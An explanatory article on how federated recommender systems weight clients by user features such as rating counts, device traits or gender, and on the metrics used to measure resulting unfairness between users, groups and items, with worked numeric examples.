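# Fairness in federated recommender systems that weight clients by user features

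## What is a federated recommender, and where do user features enter its weights?

A recommender system learns from many people's past choices to predict which films, songs or products a person will like. Most services gather those choices on their own computers, but a federated recommender leaves them on users' phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's history and sends only the changes in the model to a central server, which averages them into a new model for everyone.

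A film service that works this way might have three users: Ana, who has rated 400 films, Ben, who has rated 80, and Chloe, who has rated 20. The server gives every rating the same weight, so Ana's phone supplies 80% of the average, Ben's 16% and Chloe's 4%. The rule depends only on the number of ratings, but that number is a property of Ana, and it gives her the most influence over the shared model. A user-derived feature is any property of a user that sets how much their phone counts or how often it takes part. Besides the number of ratings, features in use include the phone's memory, the user's gender, and how closely the user's tastes match someone else's. People whose features give them little weight may get worse recommendations, and the films watched mostly by them may become harder for anyone to find.

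### What stays on the phone

Most federated recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from the recorded choices of everybody. The common version, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item an embedding, a short list of numbers learned from the data. The predicted score of item $i$ for user $u$ is the product of the two lists, multiplied entry by entry and summed:

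$$\hat{y}_{ui} = p_u^{\top} q_i$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and Chloe's is (0.9, 0.2). A film at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for her, and a film at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27, so the recommender shows her the first one. Training adjusts the numbers until the scores fit what people watched.

Chloe's embedding summarises her taste, so it stays on her phone with her ratings. Only the film embeddings go to the server, as *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes for matrix factorisation. *Federated Reconstruction* (Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2021) points out that a server with both sets of embeddings could multiply them to work out what each person likes. Some newer models replace this multiplication with a small neural network, and the phones usually share its parameters too.

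This split has a consequence for weighting. Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Client Selection in Federated Recommendation*, note that local training changes only the embeddings of items the user has interacted with. A film's embedding therefore depends on the people who watched it, each in proportion to their weight. If Ana and Chloe both rated the same film, Ana's phone counts 20 times as much as Chloe's in deciding where that film sits. Chloe's own embedding remains hers alone, but she can only express her taste through film embeddings that other people mostly placed. (The pattern of changes also gives away which films a person watched, so many systems add random noise to the uploads, or use cryptography that shows the server only their sum.)

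### One round of training

Training happens in repeated rounds, and some clients take part in each one. A client is any participant that trains on its own data, and here each client is a phone.

A training round begins with client selection. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google does this on real phones. Phones check in with the server when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and tens of thousands may be available in a given time window. The server picks a few hundred of them and sends each the current shared model.

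The next step is local training, and *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen et al., 2025) describes the standard procedure. A phone taking part for the first time creates a private user embedding and joins it to the shared part of the model it has just received. It then goes through its owner's history several times, adjusting both parts slightly each time to reduce the prediction error. In very large systems the same phone rarely returns, so in Singhal and colleagues' method the phone rebuilds its user embedding from the local history each time it takes part and discards it afterwards.

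The phone then uploads the new shared part, or just the change in it, before a deadline and keeps the rest. In *Applied Federated Learning*, Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) trained a Google keyboard model that decides which search suggestions to show. They aimed for 100 phones per round but accepted 80, and gave the phones two minutes to report. A round did not count if fewer than 80% of its phones reported in time. After the deadline, the server averages the uploads it has received, and the next round starts from the result.

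### One rating one vote, or one user one vote

The averaging method in nearly all of this work is FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$ and $\Theta_u$ is the shared part as client $u$ returns it, the new model is

$$\Theta^{t+1} = \sum_{u \in S_t} w_u\, \Theta_u, \qquad \sum_{u \in S_t} w_u = 1$$

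The client weight $w_u$ is the share that one client has in the result. Two choices are usual. With $n_u$ for the number of interactions (ratings, clicks, views) on client $u$, they are

$$w_u = \frac{n_u}{\sum_{v \in S_t} n_v} \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_u = \frac{1}{|S_t|}$$

McMahan and colleagues weight clients by data because they want the lowest average error over all data points. That average equals the sum of the clients' own average errors, each weighted by $n_u/n$, where $n$ is the total number of data points. With equal weights, the goal is instead the lowest average error over users. Chloe gets 4% of the weight in the film service's model under the first rule and a third under the second. Choosing between the rules means choosing what the service is trying to do, so neither is neutral.

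Weighting clients by data is more common than weighting them equally, and *Personalized Recommendation Models in Federated Settings* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the typical choice. In *Gradients as an Action* (2025), however, the server gives each selected client the same weight for the scoring network, and averages each item embedding over only the clients that trained that item. If it averaged over all clients, and only two of 100 phones had trained a given film, dividing their changes by 100 would leave that film's embedding almost unchanged.

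Even with equal weights, users do not have quite equal influence. In FedAvg, a phone with more data takes more training steps. With one pass over the history in batches of 20, Ana's phone takes 20 steps, Ben's takes four and Chloe's takes one. Ana's copy of the model will usually have moved further from the starting point by the time the server averages the copies, so she still has more influence on the average than Chloe.

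### Three places where a user feature can enter

It helps to write the round in terms of changes. Let $\Delta_u$ be the change that client $u$ computes, and let $\pi_u$ be the chance that the server selects that client:

$$\Theta^{t+1} = \Theta^{t} + \sum_{u \in S_t} w_u\, s_u\, \Delta_u$$

A user feature can set the chance of selection $\pi_u$, the weight $w_u$, or a factor $s_u$ by which the phone multiplies its own change before uploading it. Over many rounds, a user's influence on the model is roughly the product of the three, so it is easy to count a feature twice by accident. If the film service selected phones in proportion to their number of ratings and then also weighted them by that number, Ana would count about 400 times as much as Chloe instead of 20 times.

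Qu and colleagues report that most federated recommenders choose clients entirely at random. But they choose only from eligible phones, and the rules on charging, Wi-Fi and memory exclude some phones, mostly cheap ones. Some other methods favour clients with good data or a high training error. FedFast, which Sun and colleagues review, groups users by profile and samples from each group. *Cali3F* (2022) does something similar with metadata, and suggests grouping by region or device type.

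The weight is where the number of interactions usually comes in, and an operator could put any other feature there just as easily.

Scaling is less familiar. The best-known case is F2MF, a fairness method for federated matrix factorisation. *Privacy-Preserving Orthogonal Aggregation for Guaranteeing Gender Fairness in Federated Recommendation* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses it. Let $A$ be the average recommendation quality for men and $B$ the average for women. When men are better served, each man's phone multiplies its change by $1 - \lambda\rho|A-B|^{\rho-1}$ and each woman's phone by $1 + \lambda\rho|A-B|^{\rho-1}$, where $\rho$ is 1 or 2 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\rho = 2$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a quality gap of 0.1, the factors are 0.9 and 1.1, so the model learns a little more slowly from men and a little faster from women until the gap closes.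 Unlike the weights in a round, these factors don't have to sum to 1, and the phone can apply them without telling the server which one it used. But the phone needs to know its owner's group and the two group averages, so the system needs a way to compute those averages.

### One shared model, or a mix for each user

In the setup described so far, every phone receives the same shared model, including the same film embeddings. Recommendations still differ from person to person because each phone combines that model with its own user embedding. A growing number of methods replace the shared model with a separate average that the server computes for each user.

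*FedHUR* (2026) gives the usual recipe. For a target user $k$ and every other user $j$, the server computes a similarity score $r_{k,j}$ from what their phones uploaded, turns the scores into weights, and mixes the uploads accordingly:

$$\alpha_{k,j} = \frac{\exp(r_{k,j})}{\sum_m \exp(r_{k,m})}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}_k = \sum_j \alpha_{k,j}\, \phi_j$$

Here $\phi_j$ is user $j$'s upload, such as the item embeddings. If Chloe's similarity is 1.0 with herself, 0.9 with Ben and 0.2 with Ana, her mix is about 42% her own upload, 38% Ben's and 19% Ana's. Weighting by ratings gave her a model that was 80% Ana's.

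In *Breaking the Aggregation Bottleneck in Federated Recommendation* (2025), the server stacks these personal weights into a table with one row per user. A single shared model is the special case where all the rows are the same. *PerFedRec++* (2023) falls between shared and fully personal models. Its server clusters users by their embeddings, and each user gets a global model plus a model for their cluster. Phones upload those embeddings in protected form, so not every system follows the convention of keeping user embeddings on the phone. Personal weights don't settle the question of who counts, because Chloe's model now depends on how many people resemble her and whether the similarity score identifies them.

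### Kinds of user-derived feature

User-derived features come from what users declare, what they do, what devices they own, and what the model infers about them. These features differ in how visible they are and in what they reveal about the user. Many are proxies, which are not sensitive themselves but correlate with a sensitive personal characteristic such as gender, age or ethnicity.

Gender is the standard declared feature in this research and needs no proxy. A language setting is a milder declared feature, and it can mislead about where users are. Yang and colleagues restricted training to phones set to US or Canadian English and found that many of the participants were in India, where phones often come with US English as the default.

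Activity is the main behavioural feature. The fairness experiments in *No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* (2023) group users by gender on the MovieLens film ratings, and by activity on both MovieLens and a set of Amazon film reviews. The two features are related. Ding and colleagues show that men and women in MovieLens differ markedly in how many users and how many ratings they contribute, so weighting clients by their number of ratings gives men most of the influence over the model, even if the system never uses gender. Qu and colleagues list the size of a user's history among the non-private facts that a phone can safely share with the server. This seems too hasty, because although the number is harmless for one person, weights based on it also reflect any other differences between heavy and light users.

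Device features include memory, battery state and network. Yang and colleagues required 2 GB of memory, and they suspected that phones charging in the daytime were often older ones with worn batteries. Phones in and around India also tended to train during the American day, and the model's error rose in those hours. Even without a memory rule, charging time gives some indication of a phone's age and its owner's country. *Cali3F* describes its metadata as privacy-neutral. The metadata may not reveal identity, but region and device type are plausible proxies for income.

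Inferred features are the hardest to inspect because nobody wrote them down. The user clusters in *PerFedRec++* come from embeddings that the phones learn partly from user attributes, so a cluster can follow an attribute that the server never requested. Clusters based on taste alone might do the same. Ding and colleagues found that the lists of top films for men and for women differed by up to nearly half, so any method that groups people by taste will probably also group them partly by gender.

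### When the client is a company

Mi and colleagues distinguish federated recommenders in which each client holds one user's data from those in which each client is a platform or company holding many users' data. Two film services might use the second kind to train together because privacy law or competition prevents them from pooling their records.

When the clients are services rather than individual users, the formulas stay the same but the weights mean something different. If one service has ten million ratings and the other has a hundred thousand, weighting by data gives the small service about 1% of the total weight. That low weight applies to all of its users, however many films they watch, so the feature that counts against them is which service they use. A service can also negotiate, and can leave if it gains too little. Sun and colleagues describe measuring each platform's contribution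 fairly as an important open problem.

### How much of this is in use

Mi and colleagues report a growing number of papers since 2019, most of them limited to plain collaborative filtering. They write that collaboration mechanisms tend to favour active users, that research has mostly neglected fairness, and that the field has no common benchmark or standard training procedure. Large deployments of federated training for recommenders are hard to find in the literature. Yin, Qu and colleagues (2024) name systems at Taobao and Kuaishou in *On-Device Recommender Systems*, but those are recommenders that run on the phone, which does not by itself mean that phones train the model together.

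The clearest large case is the Google keyboard, where Singhal and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model to suggest GIFs and stickers across a population of hundreds of millions of phones. The method weights phones by their number of examples. In production, they also discarded contributions from phones with too few examples, so the lightest users had a weight of zero. Click-through on the suggestions rose by 29.3%. Singhal and colleagues do not break that figure down by type of user, and they leave the fairness effects of phones dropping out of a round to future work.

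In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a 53-day live trial with 22 participants in six countries and a catalogue of 8,807 titles. Each device trained on its owner's viewing history, added noise to its update and sent it to the server, which averaged the updates. The paper mentions no weighting by activity or anything else. Participants could switch between a personalised ranking and a more varied one. They could also choose a local-only mode that took them out of the shared training, which makes a user's attitude to sharing a feature that decides selection.

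People clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the varied ones, and Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation. But if the 1,867 recommendations were split evenly between the two types, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and more after allowing for repeated clicks by the same 22 people, so the 3.3-point gap could easily be due to chance. The trial is better evidence that such a system can run on real devices for weeks and that people will use its controls (they changed settings 248 times). It did not compare groups of users, and 22 people would hardly have been enough to do so.

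## How is unfairness between users or items measured?

Comparing groups of users starts with a score for each user. The usual offline test hides part of a user's history, trains the model on the rest, and checks which hidden items appear in the top $k$ recommendations, where $k$ is often 10 or 20. A user's hit rate is 1 if at least one hidden item is in the list and 0 otherwise. Recall is the share of the user's hidden items that are in the list. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also accounts for position. A hidden item at position $j$ earns $1/\log_2(j+1)$ points, and the user's NDCG is their total points divided by the highest total they could have had. If the test hides one film from Chloe's history and the recommender ranks it third, her hit rate and recall are 1 and her NDCG is $1/\log_2 4 = 0.5$.

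In a federated recommender, each phone can work out its owner's score and send only that number. Recommenders that predict star ratings use the prediction error instead, so a lower number is better.

### Comparing groups

Let $s_u$ be user $u$'s score and $M_g$ the average score in group $g$. For two groups, the group gap is the absolute difference of the averages:

$$M_g = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{u \in g} s_u, \qquad \text{gap} = |M_A - M_B|$$

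With more than two groups, researchers take the difference between the best and worst group averages, the mean difference over all pairs of groups, or the standard deviation of the group averages. Best minus worst is the easiest to explain, but it ignores every group in between and tends to grow as groups get smaller and their averages noisier. Worst-group performance is the lowest group average, $\min_g M_g$. An operator can close a gap by making recommendations worse for the better-served group, but this doesn't improve worst-group performance.

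(A variant called MDAC compares device tiers. Methods that correct a gap during training mostly use the model's loss in place of NDCG, because NDCG jumps whenever two items swap places.)

A gap of zero means different things for different scores. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, carry over three definitions from classification. Statistical parity requires the system to recommend items at the same rate to every group, regardless of the groups' preferences. Equal opportunity requires that an item a user would like have the same chance of being recommended in each group, which is close to requiring equal recall. Equalised odds also requires that unwanted items be recommended at equal rates. This extra condition usually matters less in a top-10 list than in lending, because a wrongly approved loan may please the applicant, while a wrong recommendation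 is only a film the user doesn't care for.

### Gaps in predicted ratings

The best-known measures for predicted ratings work item by item. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, use the example of a course recommender trained on data in which few women have rated computer science courses. For each item $j$, let $d_{A,j}$ be the average predicted rating minus the average true rating among the users in group $A$ who rated it, and define $d_{B,j}$ likewise. With $n$ items,

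$$U_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| d_{A,j} - d_{B,j} \right|, \qquad U_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big| |d_{A,j}| - |d_{B,j}| \Big|$$

Value unfairness, $U_{\text{val}}$, compares the signed prediction errors for two groups of users, while absolute unfairness, $U_{\text{abs}}$, compares only the size of the errors. If a model predicts ratings half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men on every course, value unfairness is 1 and absolute unfairness is 0, although women will miss courses they would have liked. Two other versions count only underestimates or only overestimates, for settings where one kind of error does more harm.

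Yao and Huang also say that absolute unfairness is high and value unfairness may be low when predictions for women are off by two points in either direction and predictions for men by at most one. This can't happen under their formulas, where value unfairness is always at least as large as absolute unfairness, because the difference between two numbers is never smaller than the difference between their absolute values. Neither measure captures erratic predictions within a group, because both average over the group's users before taking the absolute value. If the model overrates a course for one woman and underrates it equally for another, the errors cancel.

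Non-parity is the absolute difference between the average predicted ratings of the two groups:

$$U_{\text{par}} = \left| \bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B \right|$$

Non-parity ignores the true ratings, so it penalises a model for correctly predicting that two groups like different things. Yao and Huang simulated 400 students and 300 courses, and made some kinds of student rare, some kinds of rating rare, or both. Their other unfairness measures rose with each imbalance and were highest with both, as did the prediction error, but non-parity followed a different pattern.

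Per-item measures are awkward in a federated system. Kaur, Gujar and Jain (2024), in *Towards Fairness in Provably Communication-Efficient Federated Recommender Systems*, point out that a server that receives only changes to item embeddings can't count how many users from each group rated an item. They use demographic accuracy parity instead, which starts from each user's own average squared error, $E_u$, and compares the two groups' averages of it:

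$$L_{\text{dap}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{u \in A} E_u - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{u \in B} E_u$$

Here $A$ is the disadvantaged group. Each phone can compute its own $E_u$, so the system only needs two group averages, though computing them requires knowing each user's group. Kaur and colleagues call the model with the lower value fairer. Since the difference has a sign, a model that served group $B$ much worse than group $A$ would count as fairer than one that served both equally, so it is safer to take the absolute value.

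### Spread over individuals

Group averages can hide a great deal. Suppose a recommender has four users, two in group A and two in group B, and three candidate systems give them these NDCG scores:

| | Group A | Group B | Mean | Group gap | Worst group | Standard deviation | Gini | Share with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0% |
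| System 2 | 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 25% |
| System 3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Systems 1 and 2 have the same mean, the same group gap and the same worst-group performance. But System 2 is excellent for one person in each group and nearly useless for the other. The last three columns pick this up. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and computes

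$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j - n - 1)\,s_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_j}$$

For System 2 the sorted scores are 0.0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, so $G = (0 - 0.1 + 0.6 + 2.1)/(4 \times 1.4) \approx 0.46$, where 0 means perfect equality.

System 3 scores perfectly on every measure of inequality, but compared with System 1, group A loses 0.1 and group B gains nothing. This levelling down is the reason to report group averages alongside any gap.

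Real recommenders can look a lot like System 2. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, tested four language models that recommend items from a user's history, each with and without the user's sensitive attributes in the prompt. That made eight runs on each of three datasets (film ratings, job applications and music listening). They combined three attributes to form groups, such as gender, age and working status for films, and then applied the same inequality formulas to group averages and to individual users. These are the results for one of the models, GLM-4-9B, without sensitive attributes in its prompt:

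| Dataset | Test users | Groups | Hit rate | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 620 | 12 | 0.377 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Music (Last.fm) | 16,611 | 29 | 0.658 | 0.162 | 0.462 |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 0.054 | 0.828 | 0.956 |

Inequality between individuals was higher than inequality between groups on every dataset, and most of the individual inequality lay within groups. No individual measure reliably ranked the eight runs in the same order as any group measure, so an evaluator can't infer one kind from the other. Splitting users by more attributes generally made the groups look less equal.

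A user whose list contains no hidden item scores zero, and if a share $z$ of users score zero, the Gini index equals $z + (1-z)G^{+}$, where $G^{+}$ is the Gini index among everyone else. On the film data 62% of users had no hit, so the zeros account for 0.62 of the 0.705. Some of those users may always be badly served, but others were just unlucky in which films the test hid. If all 620 users had the same 38% chance of a hit, the index would still be about 0.62 or more. The index is therefore useful for comparing two systems on the same test users, but it is a poor absolute measure of unfairness. In the job data, half the groups had seven members or fewer, and with a hit rate of 5% most groups that small would have no hits at all, so the Gini index of 0.828 between them is mostly noise.

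### Gaps that cancel across categories

A group gap can also be zero because two gaps offset each other. For example, if women score 0.05 on managerial jobs and 0.15 on administrative ones, and men score the reverse, both groups total 0.20 and the gap is zero.

*Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) distinguishes utility parity, where groups of users have equal total scores, from conditional utility parity, where their scores are equal within every category. The score is NDCG, with each user's total split by category so that the category scores add up to it. Parity in every category therefore guarantees parity overall, but the reverse doesn't hold. In a simulated job platform with 8,000 users and 300 offers, men and women had the same true interests, but the historical data was missing some of women's interest in managerial offers and some of men's interest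 in administrative ones. As more of this interest went missing, the two category gaps grew while the overall gap stayed near zero. When half was missing, raising the share of women among new users from 10% to 90% moved quality on managerial and administrative offers by about 20% in opposite directions, and overall quality did not change.

On MovieLens, Taturyan and colleagues compared three methods for reducing gaps in recommendation quality between men and women in six film genres. CatFAIR, which evens out how often each genre appears in men's and women's lists regardless of what they want, closed the gap in romance by halving quality for women. ITFR cut quality by 21% in science fiction and raised it by 51% in horror, but the gap in horror widened. Taturyan and colleagues' own method, which can hold each genre near a target quality, narrowed every gap and changed no genre's quality by more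 than 10%.

The category gaps have an acknowledged weakness. In the data, romance makes up 40% of the films women went on to watch and 28% of the films men went on to watch, so part of the romance gap reflects a difference in demand. Counting only users interested in a genre removes this effect, but then the category scores no longer add up to the total.

Taturyan and colleagues count Yao and Huang among those who compare a single overall figure, which is true of non-parity. But Yao and Huang's value unfairness takes the absolute difference item by item, so a gap on managerial offers can't offset one on administrative offers. Demographic accuracy parity suits a federated server better, but it averages over all of a user's items first, so gaps can offset each other again. A phone could report its error separately for each category, but this would reduce privacy by revealing which categories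 its owner uses.

### How much exposure items get

For items, the basic quantity is exposure. A common formula adds up, over all users whose list contains item $i$, a weight that falls with the item's position $r_{u,i}$:

$$x_i = \sum_{u:\, i \in \text{list}_u} \frac{1}{\log_2(r_{u,i} + 1)}$$

Exposure by item group is either the share of total exposure that goes to a group, such as long-tail items, or the average exposure per item in each group. Catalogue coverage is the share of items that appear in at least one user's list. The Gini index of exposure uses the earlier formula, with the exposures $x_i$ in place of the users' scores.

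These measures often can't span the full range from 0 to 1. If the film service with three users has 100 films and recommends ten to each user, it fills only 30 slots, so coverage can't exceed 0.3. Even if no film appears twice, 70 films are never recommended, so the Gini index (counting every position equally) is at least 0.7. If all three users get the same ten films, it is 0.9. The Gini index can therefore only vary between 0.7 and 0.9, and this range shifts with the number of users, so scores from a test on 100 phones and a test on 10,000 are not comparable until they are rescaled.

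Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, found limitations in all eight exposure measures they examined. Coverage treats a film shown once the same as a film shown to everyone. Entropy, which measures how evenly exposure is spread, is undefined if any item is never shown, because it uses the logarithm of each item's share. Another measure counts an item as satisfied if it gets at least its equal share of the slots, rounded down. With 30 slots and 100 films, that share rounds down to zero, so every film counts as satisfied and any set of lists gets a perfect score.

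Rampisela's 2025 PhD thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, includes this work and extends the criticism to measures for users and measures that combine exposure with relevance. It argues that researchers adopt new fairness measures without checking what output would earn the best or worst score, or whether the formula ever divides by zero. For some measures, the original paper doesn't state the range of possible scores. The thesis corrects several measures and proposes judging a recommender by its distance from the best achievable combinations of fairness and relevance, which would expose a levelled-down system like System 3.

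### Popularity lift

Popularity lift links the two sides, because it compares what a group of users watched with what the system offers them. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020), in *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation*, measure an item's popularity by the share of users who rated it. If $\text{GAP}_p(g)$ is the average popularity of the items in group $g$'s histories and $\text{GAP}_q(g)$ that of the items the system recommends to them, then

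$$PL(g) = \frac{\text{GAP}_q(g) - \text{GAP}_p(g)}{\text{GAP}_p(g)}$$

A lift of 0 means a group's recommendations are as mainstream as its own choices, and a positive lift means they are more mainstream. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, split 3,000 users in each of three datasets into equal thirds by their taste for popular items. With a standard neighbour-based recommender on MovieLens, the lift was 0.64 for the third with the least mainstream taste, 0.37 for the middle third and 0.20 for the most mainstream. The average rating errors were 0.80, 0.75 and 0.72 respectively, so the group with the largest lift also got the least accurate predictions. Part of the difference in lift is arithmetic, because the same increase in popularity is a larger percentage of a lower starting point.

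On music data from Last.fm, the least mainstream listeners instead had the lowest lift (0.52, against 0.82 and 0.80 for the other groups), although their error was again the highest. Kowald attributes this difference to repeat listening, because the formula counts an artist once whether someone played them once or 500 times.

### Splitting inequality into between and within

The generalised entropy index is useful because it separates inequality between groups from inequality inside them exactly, with nothing left over. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, apply it to providers, meaning the sellers, studios or publishers behind the items. Let $v_j$ be provider $j$'s exposure divided by the average exposure of all $M$ providers. Then

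$$GE(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} v_j^{\alpha} - 1\right)$$

for any $\alpha$ other than 0 and 1, which have their own limiting formulas. A small $\alpha$ puts the emphasis on providers who get very little exposure, and a large one on those who get a lot. If group $c$ has $M_c$ members whose $v_j$ average $\bar{v}_c$, and $GE_c$ is the index computed inside that group alone, the total splits into

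$$GE(\alpha) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\sum_{c}\frac{M_c}{M}\,\bar{v}_c^{\,\alpha} - 1\right)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_{c}\frac{M_c}{M}\,\bar{v}_c^{\,\alpha}\, GE_c(\alpha)}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The formula works for users too. With $\alpha = 2$ and the four users from before, System 1's total inequality is 0.010, all of it between the groups. System 2's total is 0.378, with 0.010 between the groups and 0.367 within them. The group gap reflects only the between-group part, which is about 3% of System 2's inequality.

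Li and colleagues tested eight fairness methods on three datasets, tuning each to keep about 90% of the original recommender's NDCG. The methods' fairness ranking often depended on $\alpha$. On beer reviews, with one of the two underlying recommenders, the fairest of the four re-ranking methods was FairRec at $\alpha = 0$ and 0.5, ElasticRank at 1 and PMMF at 2. On video games, FOCF improved the Gini index from 0.918 to 0.894 but worsened $GE(0)$ from 9.5 to 13.2. At $\alpha = 0$, a provider with no exposure makes the formula infinite, so Li and colleagues replace zero exposure with a trillionth of the mean. This makes $GE(0)$ largely a count of the providers that nobody sees. An operator may still want to know this number, but counting those providers directly would be simpler.

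The split between within-group and between-group inequality also depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. When providers were grouped by catalogue size, most of the inequality was within groups in most settings. When the same providers were grouped by how much interaction their items get, a large part of it was often between groups instead, especially on the Steam games data.

### Equal quality, or more for those who contribute more

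The user-side measures so far are based on the idea that a fair system serves people equally well. Federated learning also has a competing idea, often called collaborative fairness, that clients who contribute more deserve more in return. A common way to measure it is the correlation between what clients contribute and the quality they receive. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, with 400, 80 and 20 ratings, get NDCG scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The correlation is 0.93, which is close to ideal for collaborative fairness. By the equal-quality standard, the 0.2 gap between Ana and Chloe is unfair and should be reduced. Giving all three a score of 0.5 would be better for Ben and Chloe and no worse for Ana, but the correlation would be undefined because quality would not vary.

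Researchers also disagree about item fairness. Some want equal exposure for all items, and others want exposure in proportion to merit, such as relevance to users. Li and colleagues handle both by dividing each provider's exposure by a target and measuring the inequality of the ratios, leaving the operator to decide what the target should be.

The collaborative sense is reasonable when the clients are companies, which bear real costs and can leave, but much less so when they are individuals. Chloe's 20 ratings may only mean that she joined last month or has little free time, and rating counts can be a proxy for gender.

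A person with few ratings may get poor recommendations under any weights, though, because the model has little data about them. Vassøy and Langseth leave methods that balance users by activity out of their survey because they consider these part of the older research on new and inactive users. So a gap between heavy and light users doesn't by itself show that the weights are unfair. To find out, someone has to train the same recommender with and without the weights and compare the gaps.

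### Which measure answers which question

For a weighting rule, a sensible minimum is the average score of every group, the share of users with a zero score in each, and the share of exposure that goes to long-tail items. The group gap and worst-group performance follow from the averages at no extra cost. Other questions need other measures:

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
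| Does one group get better recommendations? | Group gap | How good they are; differences within groups |
| How well does the system serve its worst-served group? | Worst-group performance | Everyone else |
| Are predicted ratings too low for one group? | Value or underestimation unfairness | Errors that cancel within a group |
| Do prediction errors differ, if the server can't tell who rated what? | Demographic accuracy parity | Gaps that cancel across categories |
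| Are the groups equal for each kind of item? | Conditional utility parity | Whether the groups want those items equally |
| How many people get nothing useful? | Share of users with a zero score | Differences among the rest |
| How uneven is quality from person to person? | Standard deviation or Gini index | Who the badly served people are |
| Does the system push people towards hits? | Popularity lift | Repeat use; whether people like the hits |
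| How much of the catalogue does anyone see? | Catalogue coverage | How often each item appears |
| How concentrated is exposure? | Gini index of exposure | Relevance |
| Is the inequality between groups or inside them? | Generalised entropy index | Its causes |
| Do bigger contributors get more? | Correlation of contribution with quality | Whether anyone is served well |

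## How can weighting by a user feature harm a group of users?

A weighting rule can harm a group of users when their preferences differ from the majority's and the group has little total weight in the shared model. A model with one shared number and two groups is enough to show how large the harm can be and what it depends on.

### One number for two groups

Let the shared model be a single number $\theta$, which sets how strongly a film service favours subtitled films over dubbed ones. Group A wants dubbed films, so its best value is 0. Group B wants subtitled films, so its best value is 1. A user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and their best value, so it is $\theta^2$ for everyone in A and $(1-\theta)^2$ for everyone in B.

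Write $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the groups' total weights, with $W_A + W_B = 1$. Federated averaging looks for the value of $\theta$ with the lowest weighted loss:

$$W_A\,\theta^2 + W_B\,(1-\theta)^2$$

The slope of this expression is $2W_A\theta - 2W_B(1-\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta = W_B$. Substituting that value gives

$$L_A = W_B^2, \qquad L_B = W_A^2$$

Each group's loss is the square of the other group's total weight.

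Now give A 700 users with 100 interactions each, and B 300 users with 50 each. A then has 70,000 of the 85,000 interactions. The server could weight users by their interactions, weight them equally, or give each group half of the total weight:

| Weights | Share of A and B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average over interactions | Average over users | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
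| By interactions | 82%, 18% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.145 | 0.225 | 0.355 |
| Equal per user | 70%, 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.161 | 0.210 | 0.290 |
| Equal per group | 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Each rule gives the lowest loss on the average it targets, but not on the other two. Weighting groups equally instead of weighting users equally halves B's loss, but it nearly triples A's and raises the average loss over users from 0.21 to 0.25. It also requires the server to count each user in B 2.3 times as much as each user in A.

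Equal weights per user still leave B with more than five times A's loss, because B has fewer members. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) gives an example with three items, one woman and three men. This is roughly the gender ratio of the MovieLens 100K film ratings, where 29% of users are women. The woman rates one item 5 out of 5, but two of the men rate it 1 and 2, so it averages 2.67 and ranks last. The top two items average 4.33 among the men. The woman rates one of them 2 and doesn't rate the other.

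*Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) treats unequal quality as potentially fair, proposing that the quality a user receives should follow an estimate of what that user contributed to training. But if contribution is measured in interactions, the losses in the example don't follow it. A user in A supplied twice as many interactions as a user in B and has a loss 22 times lower. Most of that advantage comes from the 699 other users in A, who want the same thing. If B had 700 members instead of 300, each still with 50 interactions, their loss under interaction weights would fall from 0.68 to 0.44.

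### Harm needs unequal weight and different preferences

If the groups' best values are a distance $d$ apart instead of 1, both losses are multiplied by $d^2$, and the gap between them is

$$|L_A - L_B| = d^2\,|W_A - W_B|$$

The gap between the groups is a product, so it is zero if they want the same thing or have the same total weight. Neither is true in the MovieLens data that Ding and colleagues analysed, where men supply most of the ratings and favour different films from women.

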